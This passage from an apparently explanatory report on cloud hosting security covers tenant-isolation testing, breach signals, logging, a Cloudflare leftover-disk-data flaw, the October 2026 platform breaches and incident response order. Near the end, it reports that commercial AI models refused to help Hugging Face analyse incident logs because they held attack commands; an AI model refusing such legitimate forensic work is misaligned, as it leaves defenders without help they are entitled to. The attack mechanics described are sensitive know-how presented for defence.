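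- If an expected connection fails, the provider treats it as an outage.
- If a positive control fails, the result is void, and the test runs again. Software that records it as a pass will report perfect isolation whenever the network is down.

The provider should also open one block on purpose from time to time, towards a dummy service, to make sure that the alarm works.

### Evidence a customer can ask for

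A customer usually can't inspect the platform, but can ask how the provider tested it. These requests are reasonable:

- The date and scope of the last test between tenants, who did it, and what has changed since.
- Whether the testers had two production accounts, and which kinds of workload they tested from.
- The list of expected and observed results, including the positive controls.
- Each finding, with the date of the repair and the result of the retest.
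- How often automatic tests run, and when an expected block last opened.
- Whether the customer may test with two accounts of its own, and under what rules.

vCluster's checklist for operators adds some questions about the design. Do two tenants ever process data on the same GPU, and if so, what prevents leaks between them? Has anyone tried to contact machines outside a tenant's own network?

According to WithPCI, a provider with several tenants must give customers covered by PCI DSS either evidence of penetration tests on the infrastructure they use or prompt access to run their own. The provider may redact the results but must leave enough to prove that the tests met the requirements.

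Other customers can ask for the same terms, though a small customer may get only a summary. A provider has good reason to hide internal addresses and details of unfixed flaws, but much less reason to hide the test date, the kinds of workload the test covered, or whether anyone repeated the failed tests after the repair.

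## Detecting a breach, limiting the damage and informing customers

Testing covers only the paths someone thought to try. A provider also has to detect when customer code crosses the boundary by another path, and should decide beforehand how to respond.

### Signals that a container has crossed its boundary

After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the security-monitoring vendor Elastic matched each stage of the attack to behaviour that defenders can watch for. Much of its list applies to any hosting platform. Most of these signals also have an innocent explanation, which the table adds.

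| Signal | Where to look | Possible innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pod tries to reach an internal address that isn't on its allowlist | Network plugin, cloud traffic records | A wrong address in the customer's settings |
| A pod contacts the metadata service | Network plugin | A cloud library looking for credentials |
| A pod asks the API server what it may do, or reads many secrets in quick succession | Kubernetes audit log | A deployment tool |
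| Someone creates a privileged pod, or one with the node's files attached | Kubernetes audit log | A storage driver or monitoring agent |
| A workload's credential comes into use at a new address | Cloud audit log | The provider moved the workload |
| A worker that should only read files starts a shell or a download | Monitoring software on the node | Package installation on a build machine |

Alarms have to be rare enough for people to take them seriously. Suppose 2% of the 20,000 pods that Larch starts each day contain a library that reports usage statistics to its maker. Larch's rules block these reports, which results in at least 400 blocked connections a day. Attempts to reach internal addresses should be much rarer, so Larch can page an engineer about those and only count the other blocked connections.

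Blocked metadata requests are also weak evidence of a breach on their own. It is much more serious if the cloud's audit log records the node's role being used for something the node's own software never does.

A credential used from an unexpected address is one of the strongest signs of a breach, since the provider knows where its workloads run. Companies can still miss it. Uber says an attacker used valid credentials belonging to its supplier Fireworks AI to read driver's licence data, and that its alerts never fired (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*).

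Elastic also tested its alert-correlation tool on mock data based on public accounts of the Hugging Face attack, so the test can't show how well the tool would have worked amid Hugging Face's real traffic.

Someone also has to respond to alerts, including at weekends, when the Hugging Face intrusion took place. Hugging Face's AI-based triage of security alerts flagged the intruder, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day.

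### Logs that have to exist beforehand

An investigator can't create a log after the event, and some useful ones are off by default. Kubernetes, for instance, keeps no audit log until the operator supplies a policy for it. A hosting platform needs at least these records:

- Kubernetes audit logs, which show who created pods, read secrets and requested tokens.
- Cloud audit logs, with the source address for each use of an identity.
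- Connections and name lookups, including blocked ones.
- Programs started on each node.
- Placement records of which tenant's containers used which node, disk and GPU, and when. Without these, the provider can't work out whose data an intruder on a node could have read.

Customer code can alter any log written inside its own container, and an intruder with root on the node can stop or falsify the node's logs from then on. Nodes should therefore send log entries immediately to a separate cloud account, using a credential that can add entries but not change or delete them. An alarm should also go off if a node stops sending entries.

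Logs can also help an intruder. At Railway, which builds and hosts customers' applications, the stored histories of build tasks contained customers' secrets, and an attacker read some of them in October 2026. Software should remove secrets before it writes a log entry.

### Leftover data on Cloudflare's disks

None of these signals would necessarily reveal a container that misuses its own disk. Cloudflare's Containers service runs customers' programs on shared servers. On September 24, 2026, Cloudflare disclosed in *How Cloudflare addressed a cross-tenant data exposure vulnerability in Containers* (2026) that customers could read data left by other customers' containers. The flaw also affected Sandboxes, a related product for running untrusted code, including code written by AI agents.

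The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Fixes Flaw That Let One Container Read Another Customer's Leftover Disk Data* (2026) explains that each server allocated disk space in 64-kilobyte blocks from a pool that its customers shared. When Cloudflare deleted a container, its blocks returned to the pool. Linux normally wipes a block before the next container gets it, but Cloudflare's settings turned this off. A new container could write 4 kilobytes into a recycled block, read the whole block back, and find the previous customer's data in the other 60 kilobytes.

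Oren Yomtov of the security firm Accomplish reported the flaw through Cloudflare's bug bounty on September 4. The researchers found leftover data in 18 of 24 attempts, and on 20 of 22 underlying machines across four continents. They said the data included databases, browser profiles and credential files. An attacker couldn't choose whose data they found, and the researchers didn't show that the flaw could change live data.

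The researchers say their scripts output only counts and format checks, not file contents. Planting a marker in a second account would have been a slow way to test this flaw, because Cloudflare chooses the server for each container.

Cloudflare first turned wiping back on for newly assigned blocks. On September 14, the researchers confirmed that their method no longer worked. But old data could remain in the disks of running containers and in each server's cache of prepared image layers, which new containers could inherit. Cloudflare retired every running container disk and cleared the caches, restarting servers during quiet hours. It finished on September 19. Retesting only the original method would not have shown that this second step was needed.

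A similar problem turned up in model serving a month later. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes it to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang, an engine for running language models. The bug exposed parts of the KV cache across requests. The engine uses this cache to store intermediate results while it processes text. A provider's tests should therefore cover reused memory as well as reused disks.

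### What "no evidence of exploitation" can mean

Cloudflare also looked for past misuse of the disk flaw. Its engineers built detection signatures from the researchers' program and from their own version of the attack, then ran them against stored disk-activity records. They found only authorized testing, and Cloudflare said it saw no evidence that anyone else had used this specific method.

That was a decent search because it looked for the behaviour itself. But The Hacker News notes that Cloudflare didn't say how far back the records went or when the unsafe setting took effect. Signatures may also miss someone who read the blocks differently. The researchers say the same disk setup affected another product, Browser Run, which Cloudflare's post doesn't mention.

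The value of a clean search depends on how likely it was to find misuse. Let *m* be the chance, before the search, that somebody exploited the flaw, and *d* the chance that the search would find it if so. If the search finds nothing and never raises a false alarm, the remaining chance is

*m*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *md*).

Suppose an unsafe setting lasted 12 months, the records cover only the last three, and the signatures catch 80% of the misuse in those records. If misuse was equally likely in any month, *d* is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. An initial suspicion of 10% then falls only to 8.2%. With records for the whole year, it would fall to 2.2%. (These figures are invented, and Cloudflare's may be much better.)

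A provider should therefore state which records it searched, what behaviour it looked for and what period the search covered. Cloudflare did give the period in a post about a different attack on its Workers service, where it said it had found no signs of active exploitation "over the last three years".

A provider can answer a narrow question more firmly, such as whether an outsider used a particular access token. When a flaw at cdnjs, a service that distributes JavaScript libraries, put a token at risk, Cloudflare checked every address that had used the token before revoking it. It found only one, which belonged to its own update program.

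### The breaches of October 2026

In October 2026, attackers broke into a series of companies that host AI models or developers' applications. In the Wiz article *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) counted at least nine by October 30 and added three more by November 3. The attackers mainly wanted stored keys to AI services, which they could resell or use at the owner's expense. Read and McCarthy found no single flaw or shared component linking the cases.

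The breach at Railway is the clearest isolation failure. Railway's own *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) explains that several customers' builds ran on the same virtual machine. On October 20, an attacker used a previously unknown flaw to read some of that machine's files, including a credential that build servers used for internal systems.

The credential was meant only for work such as uploading finished images. But Railway's task scheduler, Temporal, accepted anyone holding it as a trusted client, so the attacker could read the histories of other builds. One of those builds was for Railway's own support site, which shared a code repository with many of the company's other services. The credential could also fetch saved copies of repositories, and the attacker used it to get Railway's source code and then looked for further flaws in the code.

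Railway says the attacker eventually decrypted variables from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. EconoTimes' *Railway Says Variables in Up to 100,000 Workspaces Could Have Been Exposed* (2026) stresses that this is an upper limit, because Railway couldn't identify in its preliminary report which stored values the attacker had recovered.

Zeabur, another application host, had two breaches within seven weeks. After the first, on August 27, it admitted weaknesses in credential management, permissions and the isolation of its shared clusters (孫, 2026, *Zeabur宣布將停止營運 消保官：退費原則應以原支付貨幣返還*). In October, attackers used credentials dating from August to read 3.2 million environment variables and data from 321,810 accounts (Löw, 2026, *Zeabur stellt Betrieb nach zwei Datenlecks ein*). This suggests that Zeabur hadn't replaced all its credentials after the first breach. It plans to end all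 service on December 31.

Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for customers, had two intrusions. Attackers used stolen internal credentials in the first, which the company discovered on October 6. The second, on October 23 and 24, came through a cloud provider that hosted its research machines. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, lists billing records, parts of datasets and unfinished model weights among the exposed data. Fireworks says it has no evidence that prompts or outputs from its inference service leaked.

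Lightning AI also attributes its breach to credential access, according to Read and McCarthy. They mention an earlier attack on Lightning AI's software supply chain but don't say it led to the breach.

| Breach | Stated cause | Kind of failure | Still unexplained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Railway | Flaw on a shared build machine | Isolation failure, followed by use of a stolen credential | Which stored values the attacker recovered |
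| Zeabur, October | Credentials dating from August | Stolen credentials, at a company that had admitted weak isolation | How far weak isolation contributed |
| Fireworks AI, first | Stolen internal credentials | Stolen credentials | How the attackers got them |
| Fireworks AI, second | Breach at a cloud provider | Access through a supplier | What failed at the supplier |
| Lightning AI | Credential access | Stolen credentials | How the attackers got them |

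Among the other companies, Warp suggested that a supplier was the cause, and OpenCode blamed a "legacy system". Read and McCarthy's article gives no technical cause for Andromeda, CommandCode, Northflank, Brev, Trigger.dev or Chainstack.

Attributing a breach to "stolen credentials" also leaves out how they were stolen. A thief can get a credential from an employee's laptop or, as at Railway, by crossing the boundary between tenants. The October breaches therefore can't show how common isolation failures are.

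### How quickly thieves used the keys

Read and McCarthy followed two stolen keys to Amazon's Bedrock service, which gives access to many companies' models. Someone first tried both keys within 30 minutes of the reported credential access at the hosting company, sending one request with each during a one-minute sweep through keys from several organisations.

For the next few days, each key received only 14 to 120 unauthorized calls a day, apparently to check that it still worked. In the case that Read and McCarthy describe in more detail, heavier use began four days after the first test. The thieves then made about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, roughly seven a second, and about 90% succeeded. The key let them spread requests across regions, so Amazon's rate limits stopped only about 6% of the calls.

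Wiz chose these two cases as examples, so other thieves may be faster or slower. Still, a customer is unlikely to replace a key before a thief first tests it. In the second phase, replacing the key within four days would have prevented nearly all the use.

The total cost can be large. Unauthorized AI use from the Railway breach came to roughly $740,000, according to TechRadar (2026).

### The order of response

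A provider that finds an intruder in a customer's container or on a node should usually work in this order:

1. Cut the network paths. Isolate the affected machines, close their open connections, and save copies of their disks and memory for the investigation.
2. Revoke every credential that the intruder could have read or created, and end the sessions that those credentials opened.
3. Rebuild the machines from clean images, and give new credentials only to the rebuilt ones.
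4. Notify customers, without waiting for the first three steps to finish if their secrets may be exposed.

Revoking credentials first can fail because the platform may deliver the replacements to the intruder. If an attacker controls one of Larch's nodes and an engineer changes a password that the node needs, Larch's software sends the new password to that node. An intruder who can still reach the metadata service can also request new credentials from it. And revocation may not end an open session, since some services check a password only at login.

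Isolating the container does not stop a thief who is using a stolen credential from a machine outside the platform. In that case, the provider should revoke the credential immediately or have the service that accepts it refuse connections from unfamiliar addresses. The provider may need to replace the credential again after the rebuild.

Railway's response shows how hard it is to know when a breach is over. The attacker escaped at 07:28 UTC on October 20, and an alert about unusual calls to a registry paged an engineer at 13:58. Railway halted builds at 17:03. At 17:28 it revoked the stolen credential and restricted which services build servers could reach. It then reopened builds, believing it had contained the attack.

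Railway took its first steps in a sound order, but it reopened before it knew that the attacker had taken its source code. The attacker found a second way in, and Railway halted builds again the next morning. It finished removing the attacker at 09:24, almost 16 hours after revoking the first credential.

Investigators may want to use AI models to help reconstruct events from large logs. When Hugging Face tried this with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The company instead used an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. Hugging Face recommends having such a model ready before an incident.

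### Telling customers before the facts are complete

In *Security Disclosure* (Cooper, 2026), published on the evening of October 21, Railway advised all customers to replace every stored variable and check their logs, although it thought only some were affected. Railway had also asked AI companies to revoke exposed keys. Advising everyone causes unnecessary work, but it was reasonable given how quickly thieves test keys.

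However, Railway had paused deployments, so customers who revoked a key might have broken a running application without being able to deploy the replacement key. Railway restored builds for all plans about 26 hours after the notice. A provider should have a way to update secrets in running applications while builds are off.

In other cases, customers were notified later. Fireworks first contacted the workspace company Notion on November 2, nine days after the second intrusion, according to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). Fireworks initially reported only a small dataset, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Four days later it said that customer data might be involved, and the final dataset included transcripts of chats with Notion's AI.

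Zeabur likewise said at first that its October breach affected only shared clusters, then found that attackers had also reached some dedicated servers. Early notices are useful even if they prove incomplete, but providers should state what they haven't checked yet. Customers need the dates of possible access, the kinds of data and secrets involved, what to replace, and when to expect the next update.

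### What customers can do

Before a breach, customers can limit what a thief could do with a stolen key. David advises them to restrict each key's permissions and the network addresses it works from, send suppliers as little data as possible, and practise cutting a supplier off. A key that worked for only one model in one region, and only from the platform's addresses, would have failed as soon as the thieves Wiz described tested it. Such a key would still work for an intruder inside the platform.

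A key that expires after a day would also have been useless by the time the heavy use began, unless the intruder could still read its replacement. In April, Cloudflare (2026) described a proxy for its sandboxes that, like Tailscale's, adds credentials to outgoing requests. This design protects keys from hostile code in the sandbox, but the customer still has to trust whoever runs the proxy.

A spending limit reduces the damage even if nobody notices the theft. Suppose a customer normally makes 2,000 calls a day and sets a hard limit of 6,000. The 30 hours in Wiz's case could have touched at most three calendar days, so the limit would have allowed at most 18,000 calls instead of 800,000. However, a thief can use up the limit and stop the customer's own application. A warning at a lower threshold gives the customer time to react. The limit also has to block further calls, since some billing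 alerts only send an email.

Customers should give each hosting platform its own cloud account and keys, and keep anything unrelated out of that account. According to David, a key that the coding-tool company Cursor had issued to Fireworks gave access to a store of records from Cursor's coding agents. Those records contained other credentials, which led to a tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace cache. Read and McCarthy cite a social-media report that thieves stole about $371,000 in cryptocurrency using keys stored at Railway. An application that only calls a language model does not need such keys.

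Customers should keep a list of every secret each platform holds and rehearse replacing them all. Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the morning after the first notice. A customer who first has to find out which secrets a platform holds will probably take longer.
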